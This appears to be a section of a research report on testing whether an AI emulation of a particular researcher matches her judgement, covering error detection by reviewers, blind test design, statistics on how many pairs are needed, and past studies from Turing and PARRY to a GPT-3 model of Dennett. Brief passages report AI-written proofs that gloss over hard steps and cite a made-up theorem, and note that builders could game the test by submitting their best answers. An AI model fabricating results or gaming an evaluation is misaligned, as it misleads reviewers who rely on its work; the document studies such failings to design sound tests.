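These results depend heavily on how many errors the researcher and the emulation share. If the emulation's 25 errors were independent of hers, about five would still fall by chance on problems she gets wrong. Even if she caught only 10% of those five, she would do better than the outside reviewer. At her detection rates, she does better than the outside reviewer as long as no more than seven of the 25 errors are shared.

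| Emulation | Errors | Shared errors | The original catches | The original misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its errors have nothing to do with hers | 25 | 5 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| The example above | 25 | 15 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| A perfect copy | 20 | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The perfect copy makes fewer errors than the emulation in the example, but the original researcher misses more of them. So as builders make an emulation more like her, she becomes a worse judge of whether its answers are right.

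Correcting the emulation from her verdicts has a similar effect. If the builders fix the 9.5 errors she caught and also replace the five right answers she rejected with her wrong ones, the emulation will make 20.5 errors, 18.5 of them shared. In a second review she would catch about 17% of its errors, down from 38% in the first.

### How many errors reviewers find

The outside reviewer in the example is better than most real ones. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number. However, reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper were less likely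 to recommend rejection.

A larger trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers at *The BMJ* three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Reviewers differed a lot, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an article that discusses the trial, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper.

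Some reviewers in the trial had training between papers, which helped only slightly. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, similarly concluded from ten studies of reviewer training that training may slightly improve error detection. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods.

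Errors that experimenters invent may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, but reviewers don't seem to be better at catching real errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

At a detection rate of 30%, the outside reviewer in the worked example would find 7.5 errors, fewer than the original's 9.5, so replacing the original with one ordinary reviewer may not help. But the medical reviewers were assessing whole papers for a journal, and a reviewer who knows the job is to find mistakes may find more. According to *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws when researchers asked it to review a paper, but did better when they asked it specifically to look for errors.

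These reviewers were reading other people's work. To test whether people are worse at checking their own, psychologists had participants spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, the participants looked for small errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in their own essay and in other people's. They found fewer in their own than in an unfamiliar essay by someone else. They found more errors in someone else's essay if they had already read a correct version of it, so some familiarity helps. When other participants waited two weeks before proofreading, the results suggested that people miss more errors in their own text because it is extremely familiar, not because they wrote it. More recent eye-tracking experiments found no significant disadvantage in proofreading one's own text, even when participants had studied it first.

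These experiments are mildly reassuring about slips, because the original has never seen the emulation's answers and can put her own aside for a few weeks, which can make them less familiar. But the writers in the experiments did not believe that "student like" was correct, whereas the original may share a mistaken belief with the emulation, and waiting won't correct it.

### Experts reading AI-written proofs

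A fluent AI-written answer might hide its flaws better than a clumsy one. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says language models "would be very happy to paper over any or all cracks" in an argument. He feels less motivated to read their papers properly because they were written to be plausible, whereas a human author believes the argument is true. For an emulation, being plausible largely means resembling what the original would write.

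The most careful test of expert reviewers on such work is in mathematics. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 specialists refereed the 39 solutions. Each solution had two or three referees, who were not told which system had produced it.

The referees found many flaws in the solutions, which often treated routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones, or said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Some cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them. One solution relied on a made-up theorem that matched the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. All three referees noticed. An original would be well placed to catch a made-up result attributed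 to her own papers.

A referee's report lists only the flaws the referee found, so it can't show how many they missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses referees' reports as an answer key for testing automatic proof checkers. After leaving out one system's solutions, it counts 24 distinct errors in 16 proofs. A checker that found a real error the referees had missed would lose marks for it.

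Some evidence suggests that expert readers miss things. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 AI-written solutions to competition-style problems. The average grades for each model agreed closely, with correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, and the grader sometimes seemed to pick up details that the experts may have overlooked. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. After several hundred proofs, the organisers began showing them an AI-generated summary of each proof, and the judges reported that this made them better at detecting errors. That is only the judges' own impression, but it suggests that they had been missing some.

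### Reviewers with different blind spots

Reviewers can't find errors they share with the original researcher and her emulation, so the organisers should look for colleagues known to disagree with her. A close collaborator may know her work best but is also likely to have learned the same assumptions. A colleague who has spent years arguing that her measure of honesty doesn't work will check that measure first.

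If the outside reviewer is equally likely to find errors the original caught and errors she missed, the organisers can also estimate the total number of errors. Ecologists count animals the same way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. In the worked example, on average, the original finds 9.5 errors, the outside reviewer finds 15, and 5.7 are on both lists. The estimated total is 9.5 × 15 ÷ 5.7 = 25, which is correct.

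The estimate is too low when the second reviewer shares some of her blind spots. Suppose a former student of hers catches 80% of the emulation's own errors but only 30% of the shared ones. The student finds 12.5 errors on average, 6.85 of them also on her list, and the estimated total falls to about 17. The organisers would conclude that they had found nearly all the errors, but they would have missed about ten.

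Some evidence from AI peer review suggests that different reviewers catch more errors than one reviewer checking repeatedly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or settings review them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Similarly, a researcher who checks a faithful copy of herself is likely to miss the errors they share. For the same reason, an AI system that checks the emulation should not be built on the same base model.

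Reviewers who disagree with the original may also reject correct answers because they dislike her approach. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. It is at least as likely that noticing the bias led reviewers to reject the paper as that hostility helped them notice it.

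The organisers can reduce this problem by counting only specific objections that others can check. In the tests by Abouzaid and colleagues, for example, the referees constructed a counterexample to one solution's central lemma. The editors also told referees to ask for no more than minor revisions if a solution was correct and comprehensible, however badly it was written.

AI reviewers produce false alarms as well. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts checked 29 AI-written proofs that an AI judge had flagged as wrong and found that three were correct. The judge had compared those three with a longer human proof and marked them wrong for omitting an extra case that the problem didn't ask for. An original who compares the emulation's answer with her own reference answer can make the same mistake. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers,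 and nobody checked how many were correct. A person would have to check each comment before relying on it.

Disagreement within a field doesn't expose every error either. Two researchers may disagree about everything they discuss and still have learned the same faulty statistical method as students, in which case neither will object to it.

### Problems with checkable answers

An experiment or a computer proof checker can settle some problems without relying on anyone's judgement. *The Shape of Math To Come* points out that checking a cutting-edge paper may not be much easier than writing it, and argues that an AI system producing ten papers a year with formally verified proofs would be worth more than a system producing many unverified papers. Formal verification would have exposed the researcher's false assumption of independence, even though it looked natural to her.

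The researcher has probably made fewer lasting mistakes on problems whose answers can be checked. When an experiment fails or a program crashes, she changes her mind, and her later papers reflect this. Her false beliefs are more likely to survive on questions that nothing has tested, such as whether a safety argument has a gap. An emulation that shares few of her errors on checkable problems may therefore share many more on the problems people want to consult it about.

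### Planting errors to measure the original's own detection rate

The organisers can also use planted errors to estimate what share of all errors the original catches. If she catches eight of ten planted errors, her detection rate is probably between 44% and 97%, so they need many more than ten to measure it well. They should leave the altered answers out when they measure recognition, since an answer of hers that contains somebody else's mistake is only partly hers.

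The planted errors have to be subtle enough to be useful. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI models found nearly everything. He made harder ones by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. All seven errors that no system found were omissions of this sort. An original may be especially likely to miss omissions in her emulation's answers because she can fill in the missing step from her own knowledge without noticing that it isn't there. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying seriousness, and almost every AI reviewer it tested caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. The strongest still caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Reporting the original's detection rate separately for each level of seriousness would keep a high score on blatant errors from hiding a low one on subtle errors.

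A more serious problem is that someone else invents the planted errors, so they resemble the errors that only the emulation makes. In the worked example, the original researcher would catch about 80% of them. She finds 9.5 real errors, which the organisers would divide by 0.8 to estimate a total of about 12. They would conclude that she had missed two or three, when she had missed 15.5.

Planting her own mistakes would give a better, more direct estimate of how often she catches shared errors. An outside reviewer could look for errors in her reference answers, and the organisers could then write the same mistakes into answers to other problems, without telling her, and see how often she objects. This would take a second expert's time, and it would still leave out the mistakes that everyone in the field makes, because nobody can deliberately plant an error they believe is correct.

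## How to design a blind test of an emulation

The organisers of a blind test have to hide who wrote each answer and shuffle the answers. They also have to decide what to ask the original and how many answers she must judge before the result means anything. Researchers have compared machines with people in this way for decades, and their experiments show several ways such a test can go wrong.

### From the imitation game to expert judges

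*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

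Turing wanted the machine to do as well as a human imitator, and that standard is more useful here than his better-known prediction that judges would be right at most 70% of the time. The organisers of a blind review can apply it by asking a former student to write some answers as the researcher would. If the researcher mistakes the emulation's answers for her own as often as she mistakes the student's, the emulation imitates her about as well as someone who spent years learning how she thinks.

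In Turing's sample dialogue, a player is also asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and gives a total that is 100 too low.

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists interview both PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 of 67 right.

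Colby soon showed that this result meant little. In a draft chapter called *Validation* (1974), he describes a version of PARRY that replied at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Psychiatrists couldn't tell this version from real patients either; 34 of 69 were right. But when Colby asked psychiatrists to rate the patients on traits such as bizarreness and failure to understand language, they rated the random version clearly worse than the real patients, with ordinary PARRY in between. He concluded that a program could too easily pass a test that asked "which is the machine?", and that the test didn't show the builder what to improve.

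The real transcripts in his comparison also came from only three patients, one of whom took part six times. Sending the same transcripts to more readers gives a better estimate of how convincing those transcripts are, but not of how PARRY would do in other interviews. A blind review by the person being imitated has only one reader, so the organisers need many different problems.

A more careful design comes from medicine. MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program built on specialists' knowledge of a narrow field, that recommended antibiotics. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a test on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment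 the patients' own doctors had given, put the prescriptions into one format and a random order, and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere. These judges did not know that one prescriber was a program, and they wrote down their own treatment for each case before assessing the others.

The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 62.5% for the best specialist, and 30% for the student. Without the specialists' rates, MYCIN's would look mediocre. The student's low rate suggests that the judges could tell good work from poor. Similarly, the organisers of a blind review should compare the emulation's endorsement rate with the rates for both the original's own answers and clearly worse answers.

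Engineers use a similar test to check computer simulations of factories and other systems. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, which cites a 1980 paper by Schruben, suggests mixing five real daily factory reports with five simulated ones and asking an engineer which are fake. If the engineer spots many of the fakes, the model's builders ask how and use the answer to improve the model. If not, they may conclude only that the test "provides no evidence of model inadequacy".

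*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposes the test closest to one for an emulated researcher. A member of the US National Academies would question a hidden colleague from the same field and a hidden computer, asking for explanations and theories as in a conversation. The game would cover three fields, and the computer would succeed if the judge in at least one field couldn't reliably tell it from the scientist.

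That pass mark is generous. Suppose all three judges can tell the difference, but each one's session is so short that it has only an 80% chance of showing this. The chance that at least one session fails to show it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so a computer that every judge could identify would pass about half the time. Feigenbaum also noticed the opposite problem, that a computer far better than any scientist would be easy to spot because it would offer theories nobody had reached.

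### Why accuracy alone misleads

If the organisers show the original researcher one answer at a time and ask whether she wrote it, the share of verdicts she gets right depends both on how well she can tell the answers apart and on how willing she is to claim an answer as her own.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, separates *sensitivity* from *response bias*. In its simplest version, every answer gives her some feeling of "this is mine", and she claims the answer when that feeling passes a threshold. Her own answers produce stronger feelings on average, but the feelings vary, so those for her answers and those for the emulator's form overlapping bell curves of equal width. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Her response bias, written c, is how far her threshold lies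 from the midpoint between the peaks.

The organisers can calculate both from the share of her own answers she claims, H, and the share of the emulation's answers she claims, F:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If d′ is 0, she can't tell her answers from the emulation's. A positive c means she is reluctant to claim answers, and a negative c means she claims them too readily. In the earlier example about forgetting, a researcher who remembered writing 80% of her answers claimed 92% of them and 50% of the emulation's, which gives a d′ of 1.4. When she remembered none, she claimed 60% and 50%, and her d′ was only 0.25.

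Each researcher in the next table judges equal numbers of her own answers and the emulation's, and all of them are equally good at telling the two apart.

| Researcher | Share of own answers claimed | Share of emulation's answers claimed | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 31% | 7% | 62% | 1 | 1 |
| Very cautious | 16% | 2% | 57% | 1 | 1.5 |

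Accuracy makes the emulation look much better when the very cautious researcher judges it, although she can distinguish its answers from her own just as well. An uneven mix of answers distorts accuracy even more. If the emulation wrote 80% of the answers, a researcher who says "not mine" every time is right 80% of the time without reading any of them.

Accuracy far below chance can also mislead. UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports an experiment in which people talked to a person and an AI system at once and chose which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have been right about half the time, so these judges could tell them apart but drew the wrong conclusion. In a blind review, a result like this might mean that the emulation exaggerates the researcher's typical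 traits.

The organisers should report how detectable the emulation is, and in which direction, not just whether it passed. Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes a study that used Turing-like tests in this way to measure how well AI systems imitate people.

### Which question to ask

In a *forced-choice trial*, the original researcher has to pick one answer as hers, which removes most of the problem of reluctance. In the simplest kind, she sees two answers to the same problem, one hers and one the emulation's. She may still favour whichever comes first, so the organisers should randomise the order.

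A trial can include more answers. The Dennett test used five. Food tasters often use a *triangle test*, in which they get two samples of one product and one of another and have to find the odd one out. Some formats need far more trials than others to reveal a difference. The table shows how many trials each format needs for an 80% chance of showing that the original does better than guessing, assuming a d′ of 1 and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

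| Format | Right by guessing | Right if d′ is 1 | Trials needed | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, one answer at a time | 50% | 69% | 40 | 40 |
| Pick hers out of two | 50% | 76% | 21 | 42 |
| Pick hers out of five | 20% | 49% | 14 | 70 |
| Triangle test | 33% | 42% | 198 | 594 |

The triangle test does so badly because the judge has to compare the differences between three answers without using what she knows about her own work. It suits a taster who can't say what distinguishes two lemonades, but not a researcher looking for her own reasoning. Two answers from the same source will also differ from each other, unlike two cups from the same bottle.

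Choosing out of five needs the fewest reference answers, which matters because she has to write them. But if the emulation answers the same question four times, its answers may resemble one another, and she could find hers by picking the one that differs from the rest. Pairs avoid this problem and also seem to make judging easier, as the theory predicts. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people identified AI-written texts more accurately in pairs than one at a time.

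A forced choice doesn't show whether she endorses either answer, because she has to choose even if she would reject both or endorse both. To measure endorsement, she should rate the answers one at a time, in a session before she sees the pairs. Yu and colleagues' judges rated prescriptions as equivalent to their own, different but acceptable, or not acceptable. The middle category is useful for testing an emulation, because an answer she would accept but not give is neither a failure nor a successful copy.

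Following Colby, she could also rate each answer on several dimensions, such as which explanation it rules out first, how much evidence it requires and how confident it sounds. If she finds the emulation's choice of experiments typical of her but its confidence excessive, the builders know to fix its confidence. The organisers should choose a few dimensions beforehand, because with twenty dimensions and a 5% false alarm rate for each, at least one will probably show a difference by chance.

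Live questioning is the most demanding format, because a judge can ask follow-up questions about a weak step, which a reader of a fixed text can't do. Colby and Hilf admitted that their program would fail if judges who understood both psychiatry and computers could interview it. But the original can't question herself blind, so in Feigenbaum's format someone else would have to be the judge while she plays the hidden scientist. After she has recorded all her blind verdicts, she can question the emulation and see whether it defends its answers for reasons she would give. By then she knows she is talking to a machine, so the organisers should keep these results separate from the blind ones.

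### How many pairs it takes

Suppose the original researcher judges ten pairs and picks her own answer in five of them. Ten pairs are far too few to show that she can't tell the difference, even though guessing would give the same result on average.

If her true accuracy is p, the chance that she gets exactly k of n pairs right is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. If she gets five of ten right, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy is the value of p at which the chances of getting five, six and so on up to ten right add up to 2.5%, which is about 19%. By symmetry, the upper limit is about 81%, where she would get five or fewer right 2.5% of the time. Even an original who can identify her own work two times out of three would get five or fewer pairs right about one time in five.

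| Pairs judged | Right | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19–81% |
| 30 | 15 | 31–69% |
| 150 | 75 | 42–58% |

Colby and Hilf's result has the same weakness. They calculated an interval of about 36% to 66% for the psychiatrists, so as many as two in three might have been able to tell PARRY from a patient.

The usual statistical test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against this. A short, careless experiment rarely finds any, so the builders of an emulation could pass by running a bad test. To show resemblance, the organisers need an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the researcher can tell the emulation's work from her own and requires enough evidence to reject this. They also have to choose how close to 50% her accuracy must be, because no amount of data can show that it is exactly 50%.

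Suppose the organisers will tolerate anything below 60%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36. They want at most a 5% chance of passing an emulation she can identify 60% of the time, and an 80% chance of passing one she can't identify at all. With n pairs, the share she gets right varies around its true value with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Two conditions then fix n:

1. If her true accuracy is 60%, she should fall below the pass mark only 5% of the time. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the pass mark is 0.6 − 1.645 × √(0.24/n).
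2. If her true accuracy is 50%, she should fall below the pass mark 80% of the time. That puts the mark 0.842 standard deviations above the average, at 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.25/n).

Setting the two equal gives 0.1 = (0.806 + 0.421)/√n, so n is about 150. The emulation passes if she picks her own answer in no more than 79 of the 150 pairs.

The number depends mostly on the margin.

| Accuracy the organisers want to rule out | Pairs needed if she is really guessing |
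|---|---|
| 70% or more | 35 |
| 65% or more | 65 |
| 60% or more | 150 |
| 55% or more | 615 |

Halving the gap between the margin and 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. To rule out a result like GPT-4.5's as well, the organisers have to show that her accuracy lies between 40% and 60%, which takes about 210 pairs. Having her choose from five answers instead of two hardly helps. For the same d′ of 0.36, it would take nearly 140 problems instead of 150, and she would have to read almost 700 answers.

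Writing 150 reference answers would take her 150 afternoons. The organisers might try to save her time by having her write 30 answers and pairing each with five different answers from the emulation. That makes 150 pairs, but they aren't independent, because she will get all five verdicts right if she remembers writing the shared answer. If verdicts on pairs that share a reference answer have a correlation of 0.3, the 150 pairs carry as much information as 150/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 68, independent pairs.

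Catching a bad emulation takes far fewer pairs than confirming a good one. If the original picks her own answer in at least nine of the first ten pairs, the organisers can stop, because she would do that well by guessing only about 1% of the time. If she scores lower, they need more pairs before they can pass the emulation.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Someone other than the builders should pick the problems, because builders know what their system does well. The physician who chose MYCIN's test cases could include no more than three viral cases and had to cover each of four categories of meningitis. The organisers of a blind review could similarly set a number of questions on experiments, on theory and on whether a safety argument holds. Sargent warns that a simulation model can be accurate under many tested conditions and still not be valid everywhere people might use it. The problems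 should at least cover the kinds of question people will put to the emulation.

The emulation's first answer to each problem has to be the one the original reviews. If one answer in five could pass as the original's, and the builders generate ten and submit the best, they will have at least one that could pass 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The original would then be testing the builders' judgement in choosing answers. If the finished system will itself generate ten answers and choose among them, the organisers can let it do so in the test, as long as no person helps.

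Testers can easily overlook help they give the program. Whenever a psychiatrist mistyped a question to PARRY, which couldn't cope with spelling errors, an assistant corrected it before passing it on. No assistant did this for the patients. Yu and colleagues were stricter and gave MYCIN only the written summaries, with no changes to the program.

The original and emulated answers should match in length and notation. Milička and colleagues had GPT-4o continue passages by Czech writers, then trimmed the human and generated versions to about 100 words that began and ended with complete sentences, removed stray formatting and made the quotation marks uniform. Research answers need more care, since a researcher may habitually use a particular symbol for a quantity. An editor who doesn't know who wrote each answer should convert them all to one notation. The editor shouldn't cut a long answer to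 match a short one if that would remove an objection the researcher would have considered. It is better to give the researcher and the emulation the same word limit from the start.

The original may still remember her reference answers after a delay of some weeks, so the organisers can ask her to mark any she remembers writing. Leaving those pairs out gives a cleaner test of resemblance, but it also favours the emulation, because she was nearly certain to get those pairs right. The report should give the results with and without these pairs, and the number left out. If she remembers half of her answers, the delay was too short.

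The original should also practise with feedback before the test. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, 255 people judged pairs of texts, and some learned after each pair whether they had been right. Those people became more accurate and better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. An original who has never seen her emulation's work has had no such feedback, and if she fails the test for lack of practice, the emulation looks better than it is. The practice answers must come from problems outside the test, and the practice should be short because it exposes her to the emulation's ideas.

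Adding answers from a system that ought to fail, such as a general model with a one-line instruction to write like her, checks whether the test is sensitive enough. This system plays the part of Colby's random program. If she can't tell its answers from her own, the test is too weak for the emulation's success to mean anything. Adding a few answers by colleagues gives her less reason to mark down an answer merely because she doesn't recognise it, since a person may have written it.

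### A machine as a second judge

A program that sorts texts by style can check the organisers' editing before the original reads the texts. Commercial detectors are weakest when a model imitates an author's style, which is the case here. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 human passages and on texts by three leading AI models. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text. When the models had five samples of an author's writing to imitate, the detectors missed 13% on average, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. Two of the detectors never labelled a human passage as AI, while the third did so 3.8% of the time.

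Even a perfect detector of AI-written text may not help if a language model has rewritten every answer in neutral prose, because the detector could reasonably flag the original's answers too. To check whether style still separates the original's answers from the emulation's, the organisers can train a small classifier on some of the edited answers and test it on the rest. The classifier should use only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words. If it also used content, it might separate the answers because the emulation proposes different experiments, and the original is supposed to find that difference.

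It is essential to test the classifier on answers it has not seen, because with a few dozen texts and hundreds of features, it can sort its own training examples perfectly by chance.

If the classifier beats guessing, the organisers should edit the answers again, provided the original researcher has not started judging. If it does no better than guessing but she still identifies her own answers, she is probably relying on the reasoning or on memory. A handful of answers is too small a sample to show that the editing has removed the differences in style, just as it is too small to show that she can't tell the answers apart. But the classifier can judge far more answers than she can, so the organisers can give it hundreds of the emulation's answers and any of her old papers they have edited in the same way.

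### How far the original agrees with herself

Even a perfect copy of the researcher would not always match her reference answer, because she would not always give the same answer again herself. The *self-consistency ceiling* is how much she agrees with herself when she answers or judges the same thing twice, and a faithful copy can't be expected to do better.

People's judgements vary more than they tend to think. In the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues on political opinions, 12% of the answers that the software had not altered were on the other side of the midpoint a week later. Experts' judgements vary too. In a study Grimstad and Jørgensen reported in 2007, seven experienced software professionals estimated the effort needed for 60 programming tasks, and six of the tasks were included twice over three months. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.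 Effort is notoriously hard to estimate, but choosing a research direction is also uncertain.

Even a perfect copy can have a low match rate. Suppose a researcher is asked how to check a model's stated reason for a refusal, and she gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If she answered the question twice with no memory of the first time, her answers would match 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, of the time. A perfect copy would also match her reference answer 46% of the time, so an organiser who expected 90% would wrongly reject it.

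But a system that always gives answer A would match her 60% of the time, which is more often than she matches herself. It scores above the ceiling because it never gives her less common answers, so a score above the ceiling doesn't mean the emulation is a better copy. To catch this, the organisers can collect several answers to a few of the problems from both her and the emulation, and compare how often each answer appears.

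Her verdicts vary as well as her answers. The organisers can measure this by showing her some answers twice, in sessions weeks apart, without telling her. Suppose each verdict has a chance e of not matching what she really thinks. Her two verdicts on the same answer will then agree (1 − e)² + e² of the time. If they agree 82% of the time, e is 10%, and she would endorse on average only 90% of an emulation's answers even if she really stood by all of them. The estimate is rough unless there are many repeats, since 17 matching verdicts out of 20 are consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from 62% to 97%.

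Yu and colleagues faced the same difficulty with disagreement between experts, which had helped make an earlier evaluation of MYCIN hard to interpret. They had the same judges assess both the program and people, then compared the results. This method also works when the original disagrees with herself. Her verdicts on her own forgotten answers contain the same noise as her verdicts on the emulation's, so the organisers can compare the two rates without knowing how large the noise is.

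### Fixing the pass marks in advance

The organisers have to write down what counts as a pass before anyone judges an answer, because people who hope for a pass can see almost any result as a good one. If the original researcher identifies her own work 62% of the time, the emulation's builders might conclude that she was nearly fooled, while a sceptic might conclude that she was quite good at telling the difference.

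Recognition and endorsement need separate pass marks. The emulation might pass on recognition if the test shows that her accuracy lies between 40% and 60%, and on endorsement if it shows that she endorses the emulation's answers at a rate no more than ten points below the rate for her own. If she endorses 80% of both, the endorsement test needs about 200 answers of each kind, with the same error rates as before. Organisers who can't collect that many should openly widen the margin rather than run a smaller test against the same mark.

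The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail, and the builders may retrain the emulation and try again after each failure, such a system has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Each new attempt needs new problems, because the builders will have learned which answers to the old ones identified the emulation.

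## What tests on imitations of real people have found

The best-known test of an AI imitation of a living thinker is the Daniel Dennett experiment mentioned earlier. It dates from 2022 and used GPT-3, which is far behind current systems. The design is still useful because nobody hand-picked the model's best answers for the test.

### The Dennett experiment

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles that Dennett gave them in digital form. They wrote ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett answered each in 40 to 122 words before the model had answered any. The team then collected four answers per question from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence,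 but they never chose between answers on quality. For each question, three groups of people saw all five answers and picked the one they thought was Dennett's.

| Judges | Number | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett, nominated by him or by Strasser | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Graduates recruited online, most of whom had not heard of Dennett | 98 | 24% |

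The experts picked Dennett's answer out of five 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the team had expected 80%. The experts were less fooled than 51% suggests, because picking one answer out of five is hard. A judge with that score has a d′ of slightly more than 1 and would pick Dennett's answer out of a pair about three times in four. The experts did not do detectably better than the blog readers, although most of the experts had read over a thousand pages of Dennett.

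Some of the experts' success came from a superficial clue. Two questions asked about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames. Experts picked Dennett's answer 80% and 76% of the time on these two questions, but only 44% of the time on the other eight. The team had made the quotation marks and dashes uniform but had not changed the names.

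Dennett's answer came third on the question of whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. He replied that today's smart machines have none because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five experts picked this answer, eleven picked one in which the model said that some existing robots already have beliefs, and eight picked another of the model's answers. Participants told the team afterwards that Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with his early work, which is more willing to attribute beliefs to machines. Dennett then wrote to the team that he wished he had added a sentence, because he does insist that chess computers are very limited agents, whose moves people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

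The experts may therefore have understood his general view better than his answer conveyed it. If the organisers of a blind review compared an emulation's answer only with a reference answer like this one, they could mark the emulation's answer wrong for stating something the original also believes. Letting the original reread and amend each reference answer after a few days, before the emulation's answers exist, would prevent some of these errors.

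The model's weakest answers were much worse than its average. Nine of its 40 answers were not chosen by any expert. One of these claimed that it is impossible to treat a dog badly and then, two sentences later, that a person can treat a dog badly enough to kill it. Another answer, which one expert chose, stated that Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year, although it had come out in 2003. The team concluded that the model did not reliably represent Dennett's views, and thought that experts would have identified it if they had been able to question it.

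The team checked whether the model was copying its training texts and found only 21 strings of six or more words that also occurred in them. Most were stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". But relative to the length of its answers, the model reused about 1.6 times as many different five-word phrases from Dennett's works as Dennett did in his own answers. The team suggested that the model might be a "supernormal" Dennett, more inclined to use his favourite phrases than he is. The answers of such an imitation could seem more typical of him than his own.

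### Imitating a writer's style

Models now imitate literary style much better, at least after fine-tuning. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers trained in creative writing and three AI systems imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The design resembles that of *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, with blind choices between a human's imitation and a machine's, but the judges included 516 general readers as well as 28 trained ones.

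The results are *odds ratios*, which compare the odds that a reader picks the machine's passage with the odds that they pick the human's. A ratio above 1 means readers favour the machine's passage.

| Readers | Question | Model with a prompt only | Model fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
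| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

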